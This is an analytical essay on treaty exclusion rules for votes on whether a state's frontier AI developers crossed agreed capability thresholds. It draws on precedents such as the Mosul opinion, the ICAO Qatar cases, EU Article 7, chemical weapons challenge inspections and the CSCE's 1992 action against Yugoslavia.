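# Excluding the accused state from votes on its own AI developers' capabilities

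## The vote at issue and the principle that no one judges their own case

An exclusion rule is a provision in an international agreement that stops a state with a stake in a decision from voting on it or blocking it. Such rules matter for proposals to halt the training of frontier AI models (the most advanced of their day) once a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that the parties fix in advance and tie to an agreed consequence. The formal decision that a model has crossed the threshold is called the determination. If member states make it by vote, the state whose developer built the model votes too, and under many voting rules its one vote is enough to defeat the finding. That state is called the accused state, but the term implies no wrongdoing, because a company can cross a threshold openly or without meaning to.

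Diplomats have worked on versions of this problem for a century. The founders of the League of Nations wrote an exclusion rule in 1919. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain Security Council votes. In 1992 the CSCE, a European security forum that worked by consensus, acted against Yugoslavia without its consent. These precedents come from the law of war and peace, and how far they apply to AI is debatable.

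### From threshold to halt

A capability-triggered halt has four steps, and states could vote at any of them.

1. States set a threshold, for instance a pass mark on a named test of whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon. They vote on the test and the mark, and later on amendments.
2. Testers examine a model. States may vote on who the testers are, and on whether to send inspectors if a developer refuses access.
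3. The member states, or a body they appoint, make the determination that this model has crossed this threshold.
4. The consequence follows. If it is automatic, nobody votes again. Otherwise members vote on how wide the halt is, how long it lasts and when to lift it.

An accused state would most obviously contest the determination, but if it can block the inspection, it can prevent an adverse finding before the determination is put to a vote. An exclusion rule that covers only the determination (step 3) would still allow this.

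Fauchet (2026) reports in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common capability limits. They would not cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's proposal is a pact among companies, whereas Fauchet wants a global agreement but does not say who would measure the limits or whether companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance.

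*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed draft treaty, would restrict AI training based on the amount of computation used, not the model's capabilities. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations) and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It argues that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, and that the halt must come before a dangerous model exists, because a finished one would need controls on its use as well as on its training. The second argument counts against capability thresholds in general, unless states set them well below the level they fear.

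But the capability that a given amount of computation can produce changes over time. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If so, a run at the legal limit two years from now would produce what takes nine times as much computation today. A capability threshold doesn't have this problem, but it requires a finding that people can dispute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in the conditions for relaxing a limit: the easier a condition is to verify, the less accurately it tends to track the real risk.

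Under the draft treaty's voting rules, an accused state could block many decisions. The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to all "proactive" decisions, and either could veto any decision of the technical body below the council. The council would also approve challenge inspections, so either member could block the process at step 2. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the computation limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either member could veto that approval. Simply adding an exclusion rule would not work, because excluding one of the two members would leave the other to decide alone.

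### The likely accused, and the missing forum

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from US companies, and the best Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) are some months behind. Finke assumes a US lead of around seven months. With that lead, the United States would probably be the first state accused, and China might be accused within the year.

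A government that expects to be accused soon itself has a reason to judge fairly, or at least leniently, but it also has a reason to vote for a halt that would take the lead away from its rival, whatever the tests show. So the accused state isn't the only one with an interest in the result, and American negotiators would surely point that out. Both states are also permanent members of the UN Security Council, and each has a veto there.

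No international body can take such a vote today. The Security Council comes closest, because Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it order coercive measures against a threat to peace. But it has no agreed capability threshold and no testers, and the two states most likely to be accused could each veto the order. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Council for safeguards in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

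The other candidate is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states, including China and Russia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Its aims are international cooperation and global governance on AI, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither that report nor Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) mentions a power to test models or stop their training. In November, the Russian daily Коммерсантъ reported in *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) that five years of talks on AI safety had brought no progress.

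### Voting terms

How much an accused state can block depends on the voting rule, and five terms recur.

- Consensus: a decision passes when no participating state formally objects. *Nineteen states stay silent, one objects, and the proposal fails.*
- Majority: a decision passes when more than half of the votes that count are in favour. *Eleven of twenty states vote yes, and the proposal passes over nine objections.*
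- Veto: a single member can defeat a decision that otherwise has enough votes. *Fourteen of the Security Council's fifteen members vote yes, the United States votes no, and the resolution fails.*
- Abstention: a state attends and votes neither yes nor no. *China abstains in the Security Council, and the resolution can still pass.*
- Non-participation: a member takes no part in the decision at all. *A judge who is a party to a lawsuit leaves the case to the other judges.*

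The League of Nations used unanimity, which is formally stricter than consensus because members have to agree, whereas consensus requires only that nobody object. Abstention also differs from non-participation more than it appears to, because a state that abstains keeps its seat and can argue and lobby the others until the vote.

### The maxim and the League Covenant

The usual justification for an exclusion rule is the maxim *nemo iudex in causa sua*, that no one should be judge in their own case. It began as a rule for courts. Edward Coke, the seventeenth-century English judge, thought it so basic that an act of Parliament that tried to override it would be void. The judgment in *Oakley v. Aspinwall*, a New York case of 1850, quotes an earlier statement by Chancellor Sanford that when several judges sit together, one who is a party takes no part in the proceedings or the decision. In the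 terms above, the maxim as applied in court requires non-participation.

States applied a milder version of this principle to themselves in 1919, probably for the first time in a standing political organisation with worldwide aims. Article 5 of the *Covenant of the League of Nations* (1919, UN Geneva's text) required decisions of the Council (the League's small executive body) and the Assembly (all members) to have the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, except where the Covenant expressly provided otherwise. Procedural matters, including "the appointment of Committees to investigate particular matters", needed only a majority. An accused member therefore could not stop an inquiry by voting against it, a safeguard the 2025 AI draft would not secure.

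Article 15 contained the main exception, which covered disputes "likely to lead to a rupture" that the parties had not sent to arbitration or a court. The Council first tried to settle the dispute. If it failed, it published a report with recommendations. Under the sixth paragraph, if all Council members "other than the Representatives of one or more of the parties" agreed to the report, every League member undertook not to go to war with a party that complied with the recommendations. Without that agreement, the seventh paragraph left members free to take whatever action they thought necessary. The tenth paragraph applied the same exclusion in the Assembly, where a report needed the agreement of all the Council members and a majority of the other League members, "exclusive in each case" of the parties.

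The parties' loss under Article 15 was limited, because a report was only a recommendation, and its legal effect was to protect whoever complied with it. The eighth paragraph also barred the Council from making any recommendation if it found that the dispute arose from a matter solely within one party's domestic jurisdiction. A government whose own companies train the models would certainly try to make a similar claim of domestic jurisdiction.

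Article 16(4) went further by letting the Council expel a member that had violated any covenant of the League. Expulsion required a vote "concurred in by the Representatives of all the other Members" on the Council, and the word "other" denied a vote to the state facing expulsion. The League expelled one member under this paragraph, the Soviet Union, in December 1939 after the invasion of Finland.

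The exclusions are written into individual clauses. Article 11, which allowed the League to take any action it thought wise in response to war or a threat of war, contains no exclusion. Neither does the paragraph of Article 16 on military contributions. On a literal reading, the accused state kept its full vote under both provisions.

### The Mosul opinion of 1925

The dispute over Mosul raised the question of whether the exclusion applied beyond the clauses that stated it. British forces had occupied Mosul, a former Ottoman province, during or after the First World War. Turkey claimed the province, as did Britain on behalf of Iraq, which Britain administered. Under the Treaty of Lausanne (1923), the two governments had nine months to agree on a frontier, or the dispute would go to the League Council. They failed to agree, and by September 1925 they also disagreed about the Council's powers.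 Britain said the Council could impose a frontier, while Turkey said it could only help the parties find one, because any decision required their consent.

The Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era world court, for an advisory opinion on what kind of decision this was, whether it had to be unanimous, and whether the interested parties could vote. Turkey declined to appear because it considered the questions political.

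On 21 November 1925, the Court held that the decision would bind both states, because the purpose of the treaty article was to fix a frontier permanently, and only a binding decision could do that if the parties failed to agree. It also held that the decision had to be unanimous, since Article 5 was the general rule and nothing in the Treaty of Lausanne set it aside for this case. However, the parties' own votes would not affect the required unanimity. The Court found this wider principle in clauses like the Covenant's Articles 15(6), 15(7) and 16(4), which are cited in the headnote to the case report, the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Interpretation of the Treaty of Lausanne, Article 3, paragraph 2* (1925). Requiring the parties' acceptance would give each a veto, which would hardly fit the treaty's purpose of settling the frontier.

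The parties to a dispute could speak and vote, but their votes did not count towards unanimity. On a council of ten with two parties to a dispute, a decision is unanimous if the other eight members vote yes, even if both parties vote no. If one of those eight votes no, the decision is not unanimous, even if both parties vote yes. The rule removes the parties' veto but leaves every other member's in place. That is a serious limit for an AI agreement, because an accused state with one loyal ally on the council could still escape a determination.

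The Council's response to the opinion is at least as useful to a drafter as the opinion itself. On 8 December 1925 the Turkish representative argued that the Council could adopt the opinion only by a unanimous vote that included the parties. That would have let Turkey block a decision on whether it had a veto. The Council overruled the objection and adopted the opinion unanimously without counting the parties' votes, so it applied the exclusion rule in the vote to accept that rule. It fixed the frontier eight days later. In June 1926 Turkey signed a treaty with Britain that accepted the line with a slight change.

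In *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ’s interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019), Valentin Jeutner, a lawyer at Lund University, criticizes the Court's reasoning. The Court had invoked the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit". Jeutner replies that this rule protects the impartiality of judges, while members of the Council were political representatives in a political dispute. He argues that if the rule applied to politics, no state affected by a measure could ever have its vote counted. He adds that Article 15 dealt with recommendations, so the Court should not have applied the article's exclusion to a binding decision. Even Hersch Lauterpacht, the international lawyer who praised the outcome, called it a "bold piece of judicial legislation".

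The objection about Article 15 is strong, but drafters can easily meet it by writing the exclusion into the treaty for binding decisions too, so that no court has to infer it. The objection about politics is harder to answer. Whether a model passed a test looks much more like a question for a judge than where to draw a border, so the maxim fits it better, but whether to stop a country's leading industry does not look like a question for a judge. Jeutner's point about affected states also matters in AI, where a rival's stake in a halt may be as large as the accused state's, so a workable rule has to name a narrower class than "states with an interest".

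Jeutner also describes drawbacks. Turkey stopped taking part in the League's handling of the dispute and put off joining the League for almost ten years. The Council did not apply the Court's reasoning when Japan invaded China in 1931. It was acting under Article 11, which did not exclude the parties' votes, and Japan's vote was enough to prevent unanimity on a resolution calling on it to withdraw its troops. Early in 1932 China invoked Article 15, under which Japan's vote did not count, and the Council referred the dispute to the Assembly. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report that Japan alone opposed. The next month, Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

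## Choosing the form of exclusion and counting the votes that remain

An exclusion rule can take five main forms.

- Duty to abstain: the accused state keeps its seat and its right to speak, but must not vote yes or no. *Article 27(3) of the UN Charter imposes this duty on parties to a dispute.*
- Uncounted vote: the accused state votes, and the chair leaves its vote out of the result. *Britain and Turkey could both vote on Mosul, and neither could spoil unanimity.*
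- Decision without consent: a body that works by consensus goes ahead although the accused state objects. *The CSCE acted this way on Yugoslavia in 1992.*
- Suspension: the accused state loses its vote for a period and across a range of subjects. *The EU can suspend the votes of a member that persistently breaches its basic values.*
- Reversed vote: a measure goes ahead unless a set majority votes to stop it. *Inspectors visit a suspected chemical weapons site unless three quarters of a council vote against the visit.*

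A drafter can combine forms of exclusion. Whichever form the treaty uses, it must also specify how many votes the remaining members need to reach a decision, and existing treaties are often carelessly drafted on this point.

### Abstention and uncounted votes

Governments would probably accept a duty to abstain more readily than any other form of exclusion, because they would give up only their vote. But the accused state has to carry out the duty itself, so the duty has little force unless somebody has the power to disregard the state's vote if it votes no anyway.

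The accused state can vote as it likes, and the chair can leave its vote out of the count without its cooperation. A government may even prefer this, since it can show its public that it voted against the halt. But the chair has to know whose vote to ignore before announcing a result, so the dispute becomes whether the state really is the accused. This method also rules out an ordinary secret ballot, because a chair cannot remove a vote that nobody can identify, and that is a serious drawback if small states fear retaliation from a leading AI power.

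The two forms work better together. A clause could provide that the accused state shall abstain and that any vote it casts has no effect. The treaty should also name the person or body that decides which state is the accused.

### What the majority is a majority of

Suppose a 15-seat council needs nine votes to make a determination, and the accused state has a veto. Excluding that state removes its veto, but the determination still needs nine votes from the other 14 members, just as it would if the accused state stayed and cast an ordinary vote against. Six of those members can defeat the determination by voting no, abstaining or being absent.

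If the treaty requires a fraction of the votes instead of a fixed number, the number needed depends on the counting base, the number of members to which the fraction applies. Two thirds of 35 is 23⅓, so a 35-seat council needs 24 votes. Removing the excluded state from the base lowers the requirement to 23, because two thirds of 34 is 22⅔. This raises the number of remaining members who must withhold their votes to block a decision from eleven to twelve.

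Two calculations cover nearly every case. The number of votes required is the base multiplied by the required fraction, rounded up. For a simple majority, it is the first whole number above half the base. The number of members needed to block a decision is the number who may vote, minus the number of votes required, plus one.

| Seats and rule | Excluded states | Members left to vote | Votes needed if excluded states stay in the base | Votes needed if they leave it |
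|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seats, fixed nine votes | 1 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 seats, simple majority | 1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| 35 seats, two thirds | 1 | 34 | 24 | 23 |
| 36 seats, two thirds | 1 | 35 | 24 | 24 |
| 36 seats, simple majority | 3 | 33 | 19 | 17 |
| 27 seats, four fifths | 1 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| 41 seats, three quarters | 2 | 39 | 31 | 30 |

Rounding sometimes eliminates the difference, as it does for a simple majority of 15 or two thirds of 36. With one state excluded, the choice of base never changes the requirement by more than one vote. The choice matters more when a rule excludes several states.

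Many organisations instead count only members "present and voting", which usually means those who vote yes or no. Allies of the accused state then cannot block a decision by abstaining, but the number of votes needed can fall sharply. If the accused state is excluded from a vote in a 35-seat council and twelve others abstain, only 22 members vote, and a two-thirds majority of 15 could halt the accused state's leading industry. A drafter who wants this rule should add a floor, for instance that no determination passes with fewer than 18 votes in favour. If the excluded state counts towards the quorum, the number of members who must attend for a vote to be valid, that state and a few allies may also be able to prevent a vote by walking out.

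### The Chicago Convention and the Qatar cases

The best example of a clause that bars a party from voting but leaves open the base for calculating the majority comes from civil aviation. In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar and closed their airports and airspace to Qatar-registered aircraft. Qatar brought the dispute to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Article 84 of the Chicago Convention (1944), the agency's founding treaty, gives the Council power to decide disputes about the convention.

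Under Article 84, "No member of the Council shall vote" on a dispute to which it is a party. Article 52 requires a majority of the Council's members for its decisions. Neither article settles whether a member that may not vote still counts toward the total from which the majority is calculated. The Council had 36 seats. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates held three of them, while Bahrain and Qatar held none, so 33 members could vote. The majority was therefore 19 if all 36 members counted, or 17 if only the 33 voting members did.

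The four states asked the Council to rule that it had no power to hear the case, and they wanted the lower figure because they were the ones who needed votes. The Council kept to 19, citing its consistent practice. On 29 June 2018 it rejected their objection by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. The states appealed, and their complaints included the base used to calculate the majority. Qatar pointed out that an objection with four votes would have failed on either count. The International Court of Justice's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2020) found no fundamental unfairness in the procedure and left open which figure was right.

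In the companion case, the choice of base came much closer to affecting the outcome. Qatar had brought a second complaint against Bahrain, Egypt and the Emirates under the International Air Services Transit Agreement, a separate treaty on the right to fly across another country. Article 66 of the Chicago Convention bars Council members that have not joined that agreement from voting on questions that arise under it. The International Court of Justice (2020) recorded in its second judgment that the Council again rejected the objection, this time by 18 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. The Council again used 19 as the required majority.

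The objection failed because the Council had asked whether to accept it, so the objectors needed 19 votes and got two. If the Council had asked whether it had jurisdiction, the 18 members who voted against the objection would have been one vote short of the 19 needed to say yes. If it had gone on to decide Qatar's complaint, a finding for Qatar would have needed 19 votes from about 25 members, which is roughly three quarters of them, even though the rule nominally required a simple majority.

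An AI agreement could run into both problems. The council might vote on whether a model has crossed the threshold, or on the similar question of whether to accept the developer's objection to a test result showing that it has. If the council splits, neither motion passes, so the model would be treated as below the threshold in the first case and above it in the second. The treaty should therefore specify the question as well as the majority. The number of votes from which the majority is calculated also matters if the rule excludes several states at once, such as the developer's home state, the states that host its data centres and the state that made the accusation.

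Annexes to the *Memorial of the Kingdom of Bahrain, the Arab Republic of Egypt* (2018), which the four states filed with the Court, contain two earlier decisions under Article 84. In 2000 the United States brought a case against 15 European states over a regulation on aircraft noise. Excluding the parties to the dispute left 26 of the Council's 33 members entitled to vote, and one of them was absent. The Council rejected two of the Europeans' preliminary objections and postponed a decision on the third, with no votes against.

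The other decision bears more directly on AI, because the United States was the accused. In 2016 Brazil complained that the United States had taken no action against two American pilots after a mid-air collision over Brazil ten years earlier. The United States argued that the claim was too old. In June 2017 the Council voted on this objection by secret ballot, without American or Brazilian participation. Four members supported the objection, 19 opposed it and 11 abstained. The American agent thanked the Council and promised to negotiate with Brazil in good faith. So the United States stayed on the Council even though it had no vote in its own case and the Council rejected its objection. But the stakes were tiny compared with those of a halt on frontier training, and the vote settled only that the case could continue.

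The Council avoided final rulings for most of its history. In May 2025 it decided the merits of a dispute for the first time, ruling against Russia over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Russia had no vote because it had lost its Council seat in 2022. The exclusion rule applied instead to Australia, which held a seat and had brought the case with the Netherlands.

A protocol that took effect in June 2026 enlarges the ICAO Council from 36 seats to 40, according to ATCNews' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026). With all seats filled, a majority will be 21. With three members excluded, it will be 21 or 19, depending on the unsettled question of whether excluded members still count toward the total.

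Drafters can avoid this at the cost of a sentence. EU law has a model in a provision on projects that only some member states join. Article 330, in *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*, of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, first limits the vote to the participating states and then adds that unanimity "shall be constituted by the votes" of those states only. An AI agreement might read:

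*The accused state may take part in the discussion but not in the vote. Any vote it casts has no effect. It does not count towards the quorum or towards the number of members from which the council calculates a majority. No determination passes with fewer than eighteen votes in favour.*

The figure of eighteen suits a council of 35. Whether to keep the accused state in the base is a political choice. Either option is defensible, since keeping it in protects the accused only slightly and taking it out gives the accusers only a little help. Leaving the point open is a mistake, because both sides will then argue about it once they know which answer favours them.

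### Deciding without the state's consent

Some bodies rarely vote, so a duty to abstain has little effect in them. They usually solve this by not letting the accused state's objection block a decision.

The OECD Working Group on Bribery monitors a 1997 convention that requires countries to prosecute companies for bribing foreign officials. Teams from two other member countries examine each country in turn, and the whole group then adopts a report and recommendations by consensus. The country under review can comment on drafts and defend itself in the meeting, but it cannot block the report. In October 2008, two years after British prosecutors dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE's dealings with Saudi Arabia, the group published a sharply critical report on the United Kingdom. Britain could not use a veto to suppress or weaken it. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010,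 though the report was surely not the only cause.

The Montreal Protocol (1987), the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, excludes the accused state earlier in the process. Its non-compliance procedure sends cases to an Implementation Committee of ten parties. The accused party, whether or not it sits on the committee, may join the discussion of its case but may not help draft or adopt the recommendations. The recommendations then go to the Meeting of the Parties, where every party, including the accused, has a vote.

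The larger meeting does not exclude the accused state from voting, but this seldom matters. Its rules allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance when consensus fails, and one vote among nearly 200 rarely decides the result. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop producing the chemicals on time. The parties adopted a decision on Russia's case over its objections, and Russia closed its production lines about five years later with foreign funding.

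For AI, this form would suit governments that dislike being outvoted. It would also let the accused state take part in the discussion, which may produce a better finding. But as with Mosul, it removes only the accused state's objection, so a single friendly state can still block consensus. The bribery group and the ozone committee have managed despite this partly because they produce reports or recommendations. Few governments will spend political capital to save another country from a critical report, but governments might well do so to save it from a halt.

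### Suspension and the EU's Article 7

Suspension is the harshest form, because it reaches beyond the decision in which the state has a stake. The EU's version is in Article 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, which provides for three decisions:

1. The Council (ministers of the member governments) may find a "clear risk" that a member will seriously breach the Union's basic values, such as the rule of law. This needs four fifths of the members.
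2. The European Council (heads of state or government) may find that a serious and persistent breach exists. This needs unanimity.
3. The Council may then suspend some of the member's rights, including its vote, by a qualified majority. The member's obligations continue.

The European Parliament must also consent to each of the first two findings. Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* sets the voting rules. The state concerned "shall not take part in the vote" and "shall not be counted in the calculation" of the four fifths, so with 27 members the first finding needs 21 votes out of 26 rather than 22 out of 27. Abstentions cannot block a unanimous finding. Suspension requires the votes of 72 per cent of the other members, which is 19 of 26, and they must represent 65 per cent of the 26 members' population.

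Excluding the accused state still failed to produce a suspension. The European Commission opened the procedure against Poland in December 2017 over political control of the courts, and the European Parliament opened it against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to block sanctions on the other. Article 354 barred Poland from voting in its own case but let Hungary vote, and under the unanimity rule Hungary's vote alone was enough to block sanctions. In 2016 the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele had proposed bringing cases against both states at once, so that neither could vote in the other's case. Nobody tried this, and it is unclear whether it would have worked, because Article 354 refers to "the Member State in question" in the singular. The Commission ended its case against Poland in May 2024, after a change of government in Warsaw. By then the Council had not even voted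 on whether there was a "clear risk" in either case. Blocking that finding would have taken six of the 26 voting members, so Poland and Hungary could not have done it by themselves.

Requiring a majority instead of unanimity would have removed the shield, which was a drafting problem. But the other governments were also reluctant to call a vote for political reasons, and no voting rule would have changed that.

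The Polish and Hungarian governments protected each other partly because both were under threat from the same procedure. The American and Chinese governments are not allies in that way, but they could share the same motive. If American and Chinese developers are both near a threshold, each government may prefer a council that never finds anyone over it. If the remaining members had to be unanimous, either government could block a finding against any developer but its own.

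Suspension also requires a decision, which the accused state may be able to block. The treaty can avoid this by making suspension automatic. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its General Assembly vote when its unpaid dues reach two full years' contributions, unless the Assembly excuses it. An AI agreement could similarly suspend the vote of any state that refuses an inspection. A refusal is nearly as easy to establish as an unpaid bill, and the state could recover its vote by admitting the inspectors. Suspension makes less sense when a state has only been accused, because taking away its vote on the budget or on future thresholds would punish it before anyone has made a finding.

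### Reversed votes and chemical weapons inspections

The forms described so far require the side that wants action to collect the votes, but a reversed vote requires this of the side that wants to prevent action.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), any party that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection at any site in that party's territory. The request goes to the 41-member Executive Council, which has 12 hours to stop the inspection under Article IX, paragraph 17. The Council can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope, and only by a "three-quarter majority of all its members". Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may participate in the decision.

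Stopping an inspection takes three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. If the requesting and inspected states both have seats, only the other 39 members may vote, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them vote no, abstain or are absent. Under the Council's ordinary rule for matters of substance, which requires two thirds of all members, the requesting state would need 28 of those 39 votes. Requiring a vote to stop the inspection rather than to approve it therefore cuts the support the requesting state needs from 28 members to nine, and those nine need not say anything in public.

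The words "all its members" fix the base at 41. If the base left out the excluded states, the requirement would fall to 30, and ten members instead of nine would have to refuse to block the inspection for it to go ahead. With the base fixed, an absent member has the same effect as one that votes for the inspection. Exclusion therefore takes away the inspected state's vote against the inspection but doesn't weaken the requesting state's position. If neither state sits on the Council, all 41 members may vote, and eleven must refuse to block the inspection for it to go ahead.

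On paper this is the strongest of the rules described here. Nobody knows how it would work in practice, because as far as the public record shows, no state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one after the attack on Douma in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. Governments probably hold back because they fear an inspection that finds nothing, or a request against themselves in return. The voting rule can't explain the lack of requests, since it favours the state that asks. An AI agreement could avoid relying on an accuser by having testers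 inspect on a schedule, or whenever a training run passes a certain size.

A reversed vote suits an inspection, because an unnecessary one causes only some embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some trade secrets. It suits an open-ended halt much less well, because a country would be unlikely to join an agreement that let nine members of a 41-seat council keep its main AI developers shut down. A short halt falls in between. Under the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, an emergency change to the computation limits lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. If this rule were reversed, the change would stand for a set period unless both voted to lift it. Neither country could then cancel a limit alone or start one. This would suit a two-member council better than an exclusion rule would. But a rival could still prolong a halt for its own advantage, so the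 period would need a firm end date.

At the World Trade Organization, a losing state can get around a reversed vote. Since 1995, members have adopted rulings in trade disputes automatically unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject them, so the loser cannot block a ruling by voting against it. But appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, still need ordinary consensus, and the United States refused to agree to new members until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case. A losing state can now prevent a ruling from being adopted by appealing to a body that cannot sit. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it reversed the vote on inspections but required consensus to appoint the inspectors.

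## Excluding a state under a consensus rule: Yugoslavia in 1992

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) grew out of Cold War talks between the two military blocs and Europe's neutral countries. In 1995 it became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It now has 57 participating states, including the United States, Canada, Russia and Ukraine. Its rules of procedure have required consensus since 1973, so one state can block a declaration, an appointment or the whole budget.

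In January 1992 the participating states agreed on an exception called consensus minus one, which lets them adopt a decision without the consent of the state it concerns. They used it on Yugoslavia within four months and have never used it on any other state.

### Paragraph 16 of the Prague Document

Slovenia and Croatia had declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991, and by winter the Yugoslav army had been fighting in Croatia for months. The Committee of Senior Officials, a body of diplomats, handled the CSCE's day-to-day business. The Yugoslav delegation had long blocked documents on the crisis there, according to Augustín (2023), in *The Helsinki Process during the CSCE Chairmanship*. Foreign ministers met in Prague on 30 and 31 January 1992 and adopted the exception as paragraph 16 of the Prague Document, printed in the CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992). The exception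 has five elements.

- Who may act: the Council, made up of the foreign ministers, or the Committee of Senior Officials.
- Whose consent they can do without: that of "the State concerned", in the singular.
- When: in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of relevant CSCE commitments.
- What they may do: make political declarations or take "other political steps to apply outside the territory of the State concerned".
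- What stays as it was: the existing CSCE mechanisms, such as the procedures for sending human rights experts to a country.

The Prague Document does not define "clear", "gross" or "uncorrected". On an ordinary reading, the facts must not be in serious doubt, the breach must be grave, and the state must have had a chance to correct it. The governments that want to act decide for themselves whether a case meets the test, with no ruling from a court or panel of experts. The accused state's only protection is that any other government can object. Under paragraph 17, a follow-up meeting in Helsinki was to consider how to apply the rule. The Committee first used the rule in May, while that meeting was still going on.

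The limit on territory rules out sending troops, inspectors or observers into a country without its consent. The other states could condemn Yugoslavia or exclude its diplomats from a meeting in Helsinki, but they needed its permission to open an office in Kosovo.

The exception was itself adopted by consensus, so Yugoslavia, which had a seat in Prague, could have blocked paragraph 16 with a single objection but did not. Its reasons are unclear. It may have thought a rule limited to political steps abroad was harmless, or it may not have wanted to be the only state to object while it was losing half its country. Yugoslavia had therefore agreed in advance to a procedure for overriding its objections, something Turkey said it had never done in the Mosul dispute.

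Any similar exception would still need consensus today, since the participating states can change the consensus rule only by consensus (Schlager 2020, *The Consensus Rule*, a brief for the US Helsinki Commission). A state that expects to be the target can refuse, so the best time to adopt such a rule is before anyone knows which state it will be used against, or while the likely target is too weak to resist.

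### From May to July 1992

War spread to Bosnia and Herzegovina in April 1992, and Bosnia joined the CSCE at the end of the month. On 12 May the Committee of Senior Officials condemned Belgrade's part in the violence at an emergency meeting. It also decided that until 30 June it would take "appropriate action on matters relating to the crisis" without the consent of the Yugoslav delegation (quoted in Perry 1998, *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*).

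The Committee removed Yugoslavia's veto over a whole class of decisions for seven weeks, rather than overriding one objection to one text, so it did not have to argue each time about whether paragraph 16 applied. Yugoslavia kept its seat, and its objection still counted on every other subject.

Yugoslavia's foreign ministry protested at once that others were turning the CSCE into "a forum for accusations and punishment" and abandoning the principle that had set it apart from other institutions. In a statement that the Yugoslav mission to the United Nations circulated in Djoric's *Letter dated 13 May 1992 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (1992), the ministry called it particularly painful that this had happened in Helsinki, where governments had signed the CSCE's founding document in 1975. But it conceded that, given paragraph 16, Yugoslavia could neither accept the declaration nor prevent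 its adoption, and it did not argue that the Committee had broken its own rules.

The same statement described the decision as a compromise after days of hard negotiation over Yugoslavia's "future status and continued membership", and included thanks to those who had resisted a harsher outcome. Some governments had evidently wanted Yugoslavia excluded entirely in May and failed to get every other state to agree.

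By July they had succeeded. The fighting had worsened, and on 30 May the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro. The Committee decided that no Yugoslav representative would attend the Helsinki summit of heads of state or any other CSCE meeting until 14 October. Russia, a traditional ally of Serbia, did not object. Its new government wanted good relations with the West and had voted for the UN sanctions.

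The Belgrade scholar Predrag Simic, in *The OSCE and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, reports the criticism that the suspension had no legal or political basis because no CSCE document provided for one. The criticism has some force. Paragraph 16 lets the other states act without a state's consent, which is much narrower than excluding that state from discussions on every subject, including arms control and trade. But keeping a delegation out of a meeting in Finland is literally a political step that applies outside Yugoslavia's territory, so the paragraph's wording can cover the July decision, though it fits the May decision much better. Drafters who want to allow suspension should provide for it explicitly.

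### The date of the suspension and the number of uses

Published accounts disagree on when the suspension began. Simic dates it to 8 July. Perry's main text gives 10 July, at a plenary meeting of the summit, but a footnote places the decision at a Committee meeting on 12 July, after the summit had ended.

Most likely, the Committee decided on the suspension on 8 July and the heads of state confirmed it at their summit on 9 and 10 July. Augustín, who worked in the organisation's archive in Prague, places the Committee's decision in the closing moments of the follow-up meeting, before the summit opened, and cites the summit's journal of 10 July for the confirmation. The OSCE's *Third Heads of State Summit, Helsinki* also describes the summit as confirming the suspension. Simic also cites a statement by the Yugoslav foreign ministry dated 8 July, and the ministry could hardly have responded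 then to a decision first made on 10 July. The Committee's date is slightly uncertain because a collection of documents that Simic cites has its meeting ending on 7 July.

Sources also disagree about how often the CSCE has used the rule. The OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State* calls the suspension "the only occasion", and Schlager also counts one use. Perry and Augustín date the first use to 12 May. Simic counts a declaration of 20 May as another use, and claims that the CSCE had used consensus minus one earlier in the year to admit Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia without Belgrade's consent.

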